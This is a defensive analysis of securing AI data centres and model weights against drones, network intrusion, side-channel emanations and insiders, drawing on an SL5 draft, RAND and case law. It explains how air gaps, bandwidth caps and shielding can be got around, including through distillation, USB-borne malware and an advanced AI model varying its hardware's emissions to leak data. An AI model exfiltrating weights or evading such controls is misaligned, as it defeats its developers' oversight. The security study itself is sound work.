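MiroHost's customers needed ordinary servers, which are available in any European city, but an AI company needs thousands of specialised chips with fast links between them. It may not find a spare cluster at any price when it needs one. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to struggle to replace the US-designed Nvidia A100 chips that Yandex's supercomputers used. A company outside Russia faces no sanctions but may still have to wait behind many other buyers.

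The owner therefore has to choose between a full reserve cluster and a backup of the weights, code and training data. A reserve cluster keeps research going but costs about as much as the original. A backup costs very little by comparison and preserves the investment in them, but research stops until new chips arrive. For most owners a backup seems the reasonable minimum, and a reserve cluster makes sense mainly for a company that a pause of several months would harm irreversibly.

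Even the cheap option, keeping backups off site, conflicts with protection against theft, because the physical cap on outgoing data that Thiergart and colleagues propose would make it impossible to copy data out in a hurry. At a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a 10-terabyte checkpoint would take 100 days to copy out, and Yandex had one day between the first strike and the second. The company would have to make backups on a schedule, before any warning, and probably carry encrypted drives out under guard instead of loosening the cap in an emergency. It would also need a copy of the encryption keys in a third place, because the backup would be unreadable if the only keys burned with the hall.

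### Power, fuel, water and fibre

A war can destroy a facility and cut off its outside supplies at the same time. Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине* relays a Russian claim that drones hit electrical substations and the server rooms of MKM Telecom's data centre in the same set of strikes. An arsonist, one of the attackers on site B's list, could cause a smaller outage at an unguarded substation. Each supply usually has a backup, which has its own supply requirements.

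| Supply | Usual backup | What the backup needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Batteries for a few minutes, then diesel generators | Fuel, and working generator cooling |
| Diesel | Tanks on site | An open road and a supplier who will deliver |
| Cooling water | Stored water, or coolers that use air only | More electricity, especially on hot days |
| Fibre | A second cable | A route that does not share a trench with the first |

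Stored diesel runs out sooner than owners may expect. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site running on diesel would need 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day. That is 20 tankers of 30,000 litres, one every 72 minutes, on what may be the only road to a remote site. Two days of storage would keep the site running through a storm, but not through the months it can take to replace a large transformer in a destroyed substation.

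The same tanks last far longer if the owner decides beforehand what to switch off. Two days of fuel for the whole site would run a 2-megawatt load for about 100 days, and that load could include the alarms, cameras, door controls and the systems that store the weights. Keeping these running matters because thieves who know that the cameras fail with the grid have a reason to attack the substation first. If site B's alarms reach the police over a single fibre cable, no alarm gets through once someone cuts it, however good the sensors are. A radio or satellite link for alarms is cheap, and its capacity can be kept too low to be much use to someone stealing weights.

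Some owners build their own power station beside the halls. This reduces the risk of arson because it moves the equipment from a distant, unguarded substation to a place with a fence, sensors and perhaps guards. It also helps when the grid fails for reasons unrelated to the site. But a gas turbine may only move the risk to its pipeline, which can run as far through empty country as the power line did. An attack from the air can also hit the turbines and the halls on the same night. At the AWS site, the generators were useless during the fire because the fire department had turned them off too. The safest arrangement keeps the grid connection as well, so that an attacker has to stop two unrelated supplies.

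Clusters of data centres share these weaknesses. Роджърс (2026), in *От Донбас до Персийския залив*, an opinion piece on drone warfare, notes that the largest American sites are concentrated in a few places, including Northern Virginia, Atlanta, Santa Clara and Dallas, and argues that coordinated strikes on shared services such as power grids are very effective. The point about shared services also applies to storms. Two halls in one county that rely on the same substation count as one site when the owner plans for power loss.

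### What defences at the site can do

The cheapest physical defences are screens and nets. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, told Stokel-Walker that operators can build protective screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units. They can also hang netting or screens to hinder aerial reconnaissance. Screens would help most against nearby explosions, like the one that caused the damage in Bahrain in March. Netting put up after construction hides little from satellites.

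Olshansky says that no fire suppression system can cope with a direct hit by a bomb, missile or drone. Philip Wray, an insurer quoted by Goldman, describes data centres as giant warehouses with very expensive contents and sees little scope for hardening them against bombs and drones. Goldman also reports that insurance premiums are rising fast, that some insurers decline the risk, and that companies cannot transfer all of it. Even when an insurer pays, the operator still has to wait for replacement chips.

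Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect an approaching drone, though radio sensors miss some newer models, which send no radio signal. The law mostly bars private facility owners from stopping it. In the United States the Aircraft Sabotage Act prohibits site security staff from jamming drones or shooting them down, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and many other countries have similar bans. Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) also finds that aviation law severely limits what operators may do.

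The bans on shooting down and jamming drones are reasonable in general, because a falling drone can hit people or property and a jammer can disrupt radio links that other people depend on. Both dangers are smaller over empty land, so operators of remote sites have a better argument than operators of city sites for asking the state to station an authorised team there. Permission to jam would be less useful than it sounds, because some drones now trail an optical fibre instead of using radio, and jamming does not affect them.

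Detecting a drone is useful even if the site cannot stop it, as long as the owner has planned what to do with the warning. A drone that flies at 180 kilometres an hour and appears on radar 5 kilometres away arrives 100 seconds later. In that time an automatic system could close the smoke dampers, sound an alarm that sends staff to an inner room, and pause disk writes so that no file is left half-written. The system can act before anyone confirms that the drone is hostile, since a false alarm causes only a brief interruption. But if the site shuts down every time a hobbyist flies past, staff will soon switch the system off.

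Armed air defence is the state's responsibility, and Russia's record suggests that owners should not assume it will be enough. The Associated Press could not establish why the defences near Yandex's sites had failed, but Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said that Russia has too few systems to cover such a big country. A campus can also be too large to defend easily. Stargate UAE, a data centre project that Iran has threatened by name, was originally planned to cover ten square miles. The Emirates are now revising the plan and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities.

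Olshansky thinks a data centre in a war zone would have to be deep underground to be really protected, which he considers unrealistic. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers, estimates that burial doubles the cost, but it is unclear whether his figure includes the equipment inside. If it covers only the building, burial could be cheaper than a reserve site. For example, if a building costs $1 billion and its chips $2 billion, burying it would raise the total from $3 billion to $4 billion, while adding a second complete site would raise it to $6 billion.

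A buried hall stops working if an attack destroys the cooling equipment and power supply on the surface, but its chips survive and can run again after repairs. A second site keeps the service running but leaves the chips at the first site exposed. Burial therefore suits an owner whose chips would take longest to replace. The Week's *Data centers* reports the view that, for data alone, the cheapest protection is to duplicate it and keep the copies in safe regions.

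### Distance from the border

Connor Martin, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, told Stokel-Walker that large countries such as the United States and China have more room than the Gulf states to build far from possible conflict zones. Distance puts a site out of range of cheaper weapons and gives defenders more time to find an approaching drone, which takes about five and a half hours to cover 1,000 kilometres at 180 kilometres an hour.

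Ukraine's campaign has weakened the argument for building far from a border. Bisnow, a property news service, reports that Ukraine's long-range drones have repeatedly hit targets more than a thousand miles inside Russia, and that it has also smuggled short-range drones into the country. A drone launched from a van 5 kilometres away reaches site B in 100 seconds, however far away the border is. Distance from the border is therefore worth paying for against a state that has neither long-range weapons nor agents inside the country, but against the most capable states it gives some warning at best.

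Spreading sites apart has protected them better than placing them far from the enemy, provided that they are not all within one enemy's range. Yandex's three sites were in different regions, far enough apart that no fire or local power failure could have affected them all, but all three were within Ukraine's range. The company has since opened a new zone at an undisclosed location, and the secrecy may protect it until someone finds the building in satellite images.

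In a country at peace, a drone over the site is more likely to belong to someone nearby than to a foreign army. When the Iranian threat circulated on social media in late November, TechSpot found Americans replying, mostly as a joke, with the addresses of data centres near their homes. The Uptime Institute says that very few drone incidents at data centres have become public, so nobody knows how often such hostility leads to a drone flight over a site. A small commercial drone could photograph the site or damage exposed equipment. The owner could deal with most of that at modest cost by buying screens, a camera for the access road, and spare parts to store away from the machines they would replace. These are worth buying even if no army ever targets the site.

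## Disconnecting the facility from outside networks

A drone attack can wreck a data hall without giving the attacker a copy of the model weights. A thief would rather steal the weights over a network from another country. The most direct defence against this is an air gap, which means the machines have no connection to any outside network.

Disconnecting a facility from outside networks prevents remote attackers from probing its machines for weaknesses. If they get malicious software inside by another route, they cannot steer it in real time or have it send files back to them. Disconnection protects only the copies of model weights kept inside the facility, however. Thiergart says AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expects this to become rarer. An owner should find those copies before spending money on isolation.

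A working facility also needs things from outside, and each of them gives an attacker a way across.

| What crosses the gap | Why it has to | What an attacker could use it for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | They run and repair the site | Carrying data or devices in or out | Searches, working in pairs |
| Removable media | They move code, data and results | Bringing malware in and files out | Few working ports, one scanning station |
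| Software updates | They fix known flaws | Hiding malware in a genuine update | Testing on a separate machine first |
| Vendor maintenance links | Manufacturers diagnose faults from afar | Logging in as the vendor | Removing the link or making it one-way |
| Building-control systems | They run cooling, power and fire alarms | Stopping the cooling, or reaching servers through shared equipment | A separate network |
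| Emanations | Running chips always give off signals | Reading activity from outside | Shielding and controlled land |

Maintenance links are easy to overlook because the network plan may leave them out. A chiller can arrive with its own mobile modem, and the team that runs the servers may never hear of it. If the modem were removed at site B, the manufacturer's engineer would have to drive out for every fault. A device that passes data only outwards is a reasonable compromise, since the manufacturer can watch the temperatures but cannot send a command. Power, cooling and fire suppression shared by several protected areas are harder to isolate, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to do it.

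US guidance differs on how widely air gaps are needed. The SL5 draft requires one throughout. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a voluntary draft for AI data centres generally, calls for physical air-gapping only "sometimes", to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiley.

### Malware built for disconnected machines

The best-known attack on isolated machines is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. It drove centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The control computers had no internet connection, and investigators generally believe the malware arrived on USB drives or contractors' equipment. Stuxnet did its damage without sending anything back out. An air gap is therefore weaker against sabotage than against theft, which also requires getting data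 out.

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks then publicly known to target air-gapped networks, spanning 15 years. Four had come to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 served some form of espionage and used USB drives to carry data in and out.

*Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) divides malware frameworks that target air-gapped networks into connected and offline ones. In a connected framework, the attacker controls an internet-connected computer on which staff also use their USB drives, so the drives carry commands in and stolen files out. An offline framework has no such computer and needs someone on site. Either way, the gap slows the attacker. If staff carry a drive across once a week, the attacker may wait a week or more for the result of a command.

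According to SecurityWeek, all 17 frameworks target only Windows. An AI cluster's servers probably run Linux, but the cluster could still be exposed because administrators' workstations and building-control consoles often run Windows. The survey also covers only discovered malware, and malware built to cross air gaps can stay in use for a long time. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that attacked air-gapped systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. The group later targeted a government organisation in an EU country on various occasions between May 2022 and March 2024.

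ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning every drive before use, stopping programs from running directly off a drive, and checking the isolated machines regularly. How well these measures protect the facility depends on how often anything is carried across the air gap. If each crossing has a 0.1% chance of bringing in malware that nobody notices, one drive a week gives a 5% chance of infection in a year, and ten drives a day give 97%. These figures are invented, and a real attacker would choose when to act, but an owner can control the number of crossings much more easily than the risk of each one. A research cluster whose engineers bring in new code several times a day gets little protection from its air gap.

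Transferring files across the air gap less often leaves the facility running older software, and ESET's Alexis Dorais-Joncas warns that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems. A monthly batch of updates, tested together on a separate machine, seems a fair balance for a site with few other routes into its network.

### One isolated network inside another

Thiergart and colleagues deal with frequent crossings by nesting two networks. Most research happens in the outer one, the SL5 Network, which has no external connections. Inside it, weight enclaves hold the covered models, those that need the highest protection, and the systems that train and run them. Enclaves run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and engineers may not write and run code there interactively. Experiments that an AI model designs and runs itself take place on confined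 machines in the outer network.

The facility still needs outside data, which arrives in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software there screens it for content that could poison a model or hijack its behaviour, and a person reviews what the software flags. If the software flagged 1% of 10 million documents and each took two minutes to review, one full-time reviewer would need about 19 months, so the draft allows the company to review a sample. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection does not work well enough against sophisticated attackers, so the gap controls inbound data less well than outbound data.

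Links between distant sites run through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. If each product had an independent 5% chance of a flaw that an attacker could exploit, the chance that both had one would be 1 in 400. The real chance is probably higher, because the two products may use the same standard or software library, or be managed by the same careless administrator. A second encryptor also adds downtime. If each works 99.9% of the time and the link shuts whenever either fails, expected downtime doubles from about 9 hours a year to about 18.

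Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even this would protect a long-distance connection against a capable state, so they forbid direct network links between enclaves at different sites. Data that exceeds the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, so the strictest part of the design reintroduces the drives ESET warns about. Even encrypted enclave traffic between two buildings has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit once it leaves the protected area.

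### What a bandwidth cap buys

The cap on outgoing data is the part of the design that an assessor can check with arithmetic. The time a thief needs to send a file over a capped link is:

t = 8 × S / B

where t is the time in seconds, S is the file's size in bytes, B is the cap in bits per second, and 8 converts bytes to bits. The table assumes that the thief can use the whole link.

| Cap | 2 terabytes of weights | The same weights compressed to 500 gigabytes |
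|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

At 1 megabit per second the theft takes half a year, during which somebody may notice it and a newer model may make the stolen one less valuable. The right-hand column is safer to plan with, because developers routinely store weights in 4 bits instead of 16 with only some loss of quality, and a thief would accept that loss. An owner should set the bandwidth cap based on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

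Stealing part of a model is less useful to a thief than stealing all of it, because a model with missing layers does not run. But a thief can accumulate fragments over many small transfers, so monitoring has to track the total data that has ever left the facility as well as the daily amount. A thief with most of the weights might also be able to train the rest for much less than the original cost.

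**Distillation**, training a new model on the outputs of another, largely defeats the cap. A token, the short chunk of text that a language model writes at each step, takes up about 4 bytes, so a link of 1 megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens a second. In the 185 days needed to send the full weights, it could carry 500 billion tokens. Limits on who may query the model therefore matter more against distillation than the cap. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary, which would also deny an imitator some of the most useful training material.

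An attacker with control inside the enclave could instead distil a smaller model there and send that out. Sending a 50-gigabyte model would take less than five days at the tightest cap in the table. The main obstacle to this is the rule that only signed code may run.

Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap also assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. A site that generates a million tokens a second for customers needs about 32 megabits per second of outbound bandwidth, and at that rate 2 terabytes could leave in six days. A research site could operate under a far lower cap. The draft sets no threshold and calls for other controls where the assumption fails.

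A bandwidth cap does not stop small secrets from leaving. A 256-bit encryption key crosses a link of 1 megabit per second in a quarter of a millisecond, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup drive needs only the key to read it. The draft therefore keeps the accelerators' keys in dedicated hardware that the host computer cannot read. Research ideas are nearly as compact, and RAND identified 44 ways of attacking them. The cap also does not limit data carried out by hand, so someone who walks out with a 2-terabyte drive in ten minutes has moved data at 27 gigabits per second.

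Secrets of this size can also hide inside permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible hiding places as the timing of data packets, the analogue properties of the signal, and the headers that carry addressing information, and specifies a gateway that erases these channels. The gateway is part of a scheme for verifying international agreements on AI, in which taps on every cable record a short fingerprint of all data entering or leaving, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint. An ordinary owner could use the gateway without the auditor. It is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

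### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's secure inference data centre avoids much of this difficulty by excluding research, so its software can stay unchanged and little needs to cross the boundary.

The facility's one-way links are data diodes, typically optical fibres with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A site that answers questions needs at least two one-way paths, one for the questions and one for the answers. An outside attacker then cannot send commands in along the path that carries answers out. A compromised machine inside can still send data out through the outbound diode, so the site also needs a bandwidth cap.

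RAND also divides the system into partitions, so that an attacker who takes over the part that reads users' questions does not automatically reach the weights. Engineers formally verify the protocols between the partitions, meaning they prove mathematically that the protocols meet their specification. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, so RAND wants minimal, purpose-built features at every stage of design, from the first concept down to the circuits. A proof covers only what is in the specification, so a component that has been proved correct can still leak information through radio emissions if the specification omits them.

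RAND acknowledges that the design's restricted physical access, limited connectivity and fixed software narrow its use. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that releases a new model every few months would have to open the boundary to load each one, and a company that serves millions of customers would need far more connectivity. RAND also says that the facilities can be built today with proven technologies, but urges interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping. The individual technologies may well be proven, but the combined design has not yet been shown to work at an acceptable cost.

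### Signals that leave without a cable

Both designs also need protection against emanations, the unintended signals that running equipment gives off. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of these signals and for the standards that limit them. Research on emanations from AI chips has advanced quickly since 2025, although most of it concerns single machines in laboratories.

At a security conference in 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented ModelSpy, which uses a GPU's radio emissions to infer a neural network's architecture, meaning the arrangement and settings of its layers. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) reports that it works from up to six metres away, even through walls. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports up to 97.6% accuracy in identifying layer structure. The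 architecture is valuable to an attacker, who would still lack the model's weights.

Recovering weights has so far taken much closer access. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) summarises an earlier attack, BarraCUDA, which recovered weights from a small Nvidia chip. The attacker had the device in hand, knew the architecture, chose the inputs, and recorded about 15 million measurements over ten days with a probe beside the processor. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) also used a probe close to the chip, and extracted parameters from Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the AI arithmetic on current GPUs. In exploratory work at a distance, they detected leakage from a GPU running language models 100 centimetres away through glass.

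A facility's power draw also leaks information about its computation. *Energon* (2025) contains power recordings from an Nvidia A40, a data-centre chip, in which each language model produced a distinct pattern that depended on its size. An eavesdropper at the substation would see only the combined draw of thousands of chips and learn much less, but could probably still tell when a training run starts and stops. Power conditioning, which filters the supply between the grid and the racks, removes more of this information.

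*PAGE404* (2026) shows that data can leak between customers using separate partitions of one GPU, through the hardware that moves data between the GPU's memory and the host computer's. Two cooperating programs could pass 8,100 bits per second across the partition without an antenna, with 4% errors. At that rate 2 terabytes would take about 63 years, but an encryption key would take a thirtieth of a second. The owner can prevent this by never sharing a chip between customers.

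None of these experiments copied a large model's weights out of a working data hall, where hundreds of chips transmit at once. This is only moderately reassuring, because a well-funded state may know more than the published work shows. IAPS notes that independent researchers struggle to study AI hardware because its designs are secret. For now the most exposed assets are small ones, such as keys, architectures and perhaps users' text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about extracting prompts and output from language models on small devices outside data centres.

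The main defence is metal shielding. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for systems that process covered models, to a US National Security Agency specification of 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. That reduction leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. The racks stand in shielded rooms that admit no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, partly because an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. The team has not settled whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels. Any pipe, cable or door can let signals through a shield, so the owner also has to test the racks after installation and after any change.

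Controlled land adds to the shielding, and this is where a remote site has an advantage. Well away from the source, the extra loss from moving the eavesdropper back from distance d₁ to distance d₂ is:

Loss in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(d₂ / d₁)

At site A, an eavesdropper might rent the office next door and sit six metres from a rack. If site B's owner controls 600 metres of ground in every direction, the signal at the fence is 40 decibels weaker than at six metres. The rack's shielding weakens the signal much more than that, but a technician can defeat it by leaving the door open. Better antennas and longer recordings recover some of the signal lost over distance, so ModelSpy's six metres is not a safe limit. The distance helps only if guards would notice and remove a parked van, and it doesn't protect against a device placed inside the hall.

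## Staff, contractors and visitors with legitimate access

An insider is anyone, including a contractor, guard or vendor, who misuses legitimate access. Guards have no reason to stop a technician who carries a toolbag into the hall every day. The timeline calculation starts from an alarm, so it doesn't cover someone whose badge opens the door. The owner has to limit what each person can do inside and find other ways to notice misuse.

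### Who goes in and what they could do

| Who | Why they enter | How they could misuse their access |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | Replace failed parts | Take a drive, attach a device or cause damage during a repair |
| Vendors' engineers | Service chips, power and cooling | The same, with tools and spares that site staff may not recognise |
| Cleaners | Work in many rooms, often after others leave | Photograph screens, leave a device or hold a door open |
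| Guards | Patrol, control doors and judge alarms | Ignore an alarm or admit an accomplice |
| Construction crews | Build and extend halls | Pass on the layout, leave a weak point or take materials |
| Drivers and disposal firms | Carry equipment in and out | Divert chips or drives |
| Visitors | Inspect, audit or tour | Observe, or slip away from an escort |

Guards are the hardest group to protect against because the owner relies on them to catch everyone else. At Y-12, officers carelessly dismissed genuine alarms, and a corrupt guard could do the same deliberately and claim it was a mistake. The guard who judges alarms should therefore not be able to edit the alarm log, and someone at another site should review a sample of dismissed alarms.

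Construction crews are hard to check because the owner often knows them only as names on a contractor's list. WTOP's *3 Loudoun Co. men charged in $250,000 embezzlement scheme* (2022) reports charges over an alleged scheme in Loudoun County, Virginia, in which two employees of an electrical firm worked with outsiders to invent workers who never appeared on site. The accusation is about false wages and stolen copper, and the report does not identify any of the sites as a data centre. But if an owner issued badges from such a list, some would be for people who did not exist. Checking each worker's identity in person first would prevent this.

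*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) breaks insider risk at AI companies into means, motive and opportunity. Motive is the hardest to see. A thief may apply for a job to steal, but a trusted technician can also fall into debt, quarrel with a manager or receive a threat against relatives abroad. Some people help an attacker without realising it, for example by lending a colleague a badge. A facility's owner can do most about opportunity, starting by limiting how many people have access.

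### Why the number of people matters

Suppose that each person with unescorted access has the same chance p of being compromised, meaning willing to act for an attacker or against the owner. With n such people, the chance that at least one is compromised is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person with unescorted access independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, a site with 200 such people has a 63% chance of at least one compromised insider, and a site with 30 has a 14% chance. The 0.5% rate is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure. At a tenth of that rate, the chances would be about 10% and 1.5%, so giving fewer people access would still clearly reduce the risk.

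The owner should count everyone who holds access while the asset is valuable, which will be more than the number of posts. If a quarter of the 200 people leave each year and the owner replaces them, 400 people will have held access after four years, and the chance rises to 87%. Guards count too, so giving free access to the 21 people who staff a five-person response force in shifts would raise the 30-person site's chance from 14% to 23%. The guards could instead carry emergency keys that trigger an alarm when used.

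The formula assumes that people become compromised separately and by chance, but a foreign intelligence service chooses whom to approach. If it can approach ten employees a year, with a 5% chance of success each time, it has a 40% chance of recruiting someone whether the site employs 30 people or 200, so cutting the staff to 30 does not reduce this risk. Reporting helps against this attacker. If one in five of the people approached tells the security team, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten approaches is reported. Staff will report more readily if they do not lose their access for doing so.

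Attackers can coerce even a person with a spotless record into helping them. This may be easier in a small town with one large employer, where outsiders can quickly learn who works at the site and where their children go to school. The owner needs to give staff a confidential way to ask for help before they give in.

Grievances also spread, so a pay cut that raised everyone's rate from 0.5% to 3% would increase the 30-person site's chance from 14% to 60%. Each member of a small crew can also do more harm. At a large site, one person might order parts, another receive them and a third install them, while at site B a single technician might do all three jobs and be the only one who knows how many parts there should be. A small crew is still preferable as long as the owner does not let one person control a whole process.

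### What the prosecutions show

Criminal cases provide detailed public evidence about insiders, but they include only the people somebody caught, and few of them concern data centres.

The best-known AI case is Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputing systems. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 until May 2, 2023, and downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors put the total at more than 500 files. A later indictment put it at more than 1,000. Prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about his roles at two Chinese technology companies. They also alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge several times so that he would seem to be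 at the office while he was in China promoting one of the companies.

A ban on outside connections would have blocked the uploads but would not have exposed the badge trick. An entry log records only that a card opened a door. Google might have noticed the mismatch if it had compared the log with the locations of Ding's logins, assuming he logged in while he was away.

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the verdict in August. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade secret convictions stand. In September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s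 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

An IT contractor who stole more than 4,800 phones from the US Department of Justice received a prison sentence two days longer than Ding's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Department of Justice Contractor Sentenced to Prison* (2026) reports that the scheme came to light when a woman in Kentucky found that an iPhone she had bought online belonged to the department and contacted it. By then the department had lost more than $1.3 million, much of which it might have saved by comparing the phones it paid for with the phones its staff were using. Sentences this short suggest that an owner should not rely on the threat of prison to deter insiders.

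Old equipment is also at risk. Resource Recycling (2025) reports that Nikhil Parekh, who worked for an IT disposal company, admitted stealing and selling devices that he and others should have sent for destruction. The investigation focused on 500 devices, but Parekh could not remember how many thousands he had stolen. Many had undergone little or no data destruction and remain missing, according to Resource Recycling. A compute facility can avoid this by shredding its drives on site, with two people watching, before the disposal firm arrives.

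### Designing jobs so that fewer people need access

The cheapest control is to remove people's reasons for entering the data hall. If the cooling pumps stand in a gallery outside it, the firm that maintains them never needs to go in. Technicians can sweep the hall themselves, so cleaners don't need access. When a server fails, a technician can wheel it out to a repair bench after someone removes its drives, so the manufacturer's engineer doesn't need access to the racks.

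The owner can then split the tasks that remain. The person who approves a new badge should not print it, and the person who orders spare parts should not count them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Department Contractor Pleads Guilty to Stealing Computers* describes a contractor who stole up to 16 government computers and was responsible for configuring machines before anyone else received them. One person in that position can remove a machine before its future user knows it exists.

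### Vetting and the five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the covered models and to security-critical infrastructure. The company reviews these designations every year.

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline vetting, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
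| SenL-2 | Between SenL-1 and SenL-4 in depth, with the same monitoring as SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Between SenL-1 and SenL-4 in depth | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and with referees | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of joint approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5, weight custodians | As SenL-4, repeated every 13 months, with intensive monitoring | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after they leave |

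Staff at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company checks their answers against any sources a private employer may lawfully use. The government can check more sources. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes a government process of up to six steps that includes searches of federal financial and law enforcement databases. Officials then enrol the person in continuous vetting, an automated system that keeps checking seven categories of information, including credit, terrorism, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity. A private employer can buy a credit report but normally has no access to the government's files on the other categories.

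Thiergart and colleagues call their framework the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible for private companies, but think that companies may still need the government's help. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs US defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The memorandum lists help with vetting among the possible forms of assistance.

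Clearance has not stopped insiders, though. The contractor who took the State Department's computers held a clearance. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a general manager at a US defence contractor sold secrets about its cyber capabilities to a broker whose clients include the Russian government, and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. An owner should welcome access to government databases but still design the site assuming that vetting will miss some people.

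Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 0.5% of them are compromised, and vetting flags 60% of the compromised applicants and 5% of the honest ones. Vetting would catch three of the five compromised applicants and flag about 50 honest ones. If the company rejects everyone it flags, the share of compromised people among the remaining applicants falls from 0.5% to about 0.2%. The chance of at least one insider then falls from 63% to 34% at the 200-person site and from 14% to 6% at the 30-person site. Vetting on this scale is valuable, but cutting the headcount from 200 to 30 reduces the chance of an insider more, from 63% to 14% without any vetting.

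The 50 honest people in this example are relevant to a dispute about privacy law. In California, where most leading US AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an investigative report on an applicant must disclose the inquiry, obtain written permission and let the applicant request a copy. Just Security quotes testimony from Tom Lyons, of an organisation that works against economic espionage, that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence because applicants should not see counterintelligence assessments. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined roles.

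Lyons has a point that spies could learn from the report what investigators know. But an honest applicant who cannot see the report cannot correct it, and in the example, about 17 honest people are flagged for every spy. If the state keeps the evidence secret, it should at least let applicants appeal to someone who can read it.

Vetting by nationality would be a poor substitute for assessing individuals. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to an estimate cited by Just Security. The publication favours examining a person's conduct and ties, such as regular travel or business interests, with more thorough checks on the few people who could move model weights. US rules on defence exports already take a similar approach for some transfers.

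Hiring checks would probably not have caught Ding, who began copying about three years after he joined. Vetting is only one of the seven personnel standards in the Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021), UK government guidance for industry. The others include continuing checks, investigation and security culture.

### Escorting everyone else

Under the SL5 draft, only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 holder beside them throughout, and the company logs all their activities.

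This rule could enlarge the group it is meant to keep small. An office connected to the SL5 Network is also a Red Zone, so a company with 300 researchers in one would have to escort them at their desks or raise them all to SenL-5. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, a group of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one compromised insider. A better rule would require the strictest clearance for rooms that contain weights but not for rooms that contain only terminals.

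Escorts also need to understand what they see. A guard can keep a visitor out of the wrong aisle but may not know whether an engineer is testing a circuit board or altering it, so a technician should accompany anyone who opens a machine. That takes up skilled staff. If site B brought in 20 engineers for a cooling upgrade and assigned one escort to every four, it would need five escorts per shift.

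Building work is easier to manage if the crews finish before the hall holds anything secret. The owner can treat a new hall as a Black Zone, the draft's term for an area with no network path to protected information. Ordinary contractors can then work there until the hall is complete. Inspectors would have to check what the crews left behind before anyone connected the hall.

### Two people at all times

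The draft's two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Dual authorisation, the equivalent for computer commands, requires two people to approve an operation before the system carries it out. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian.

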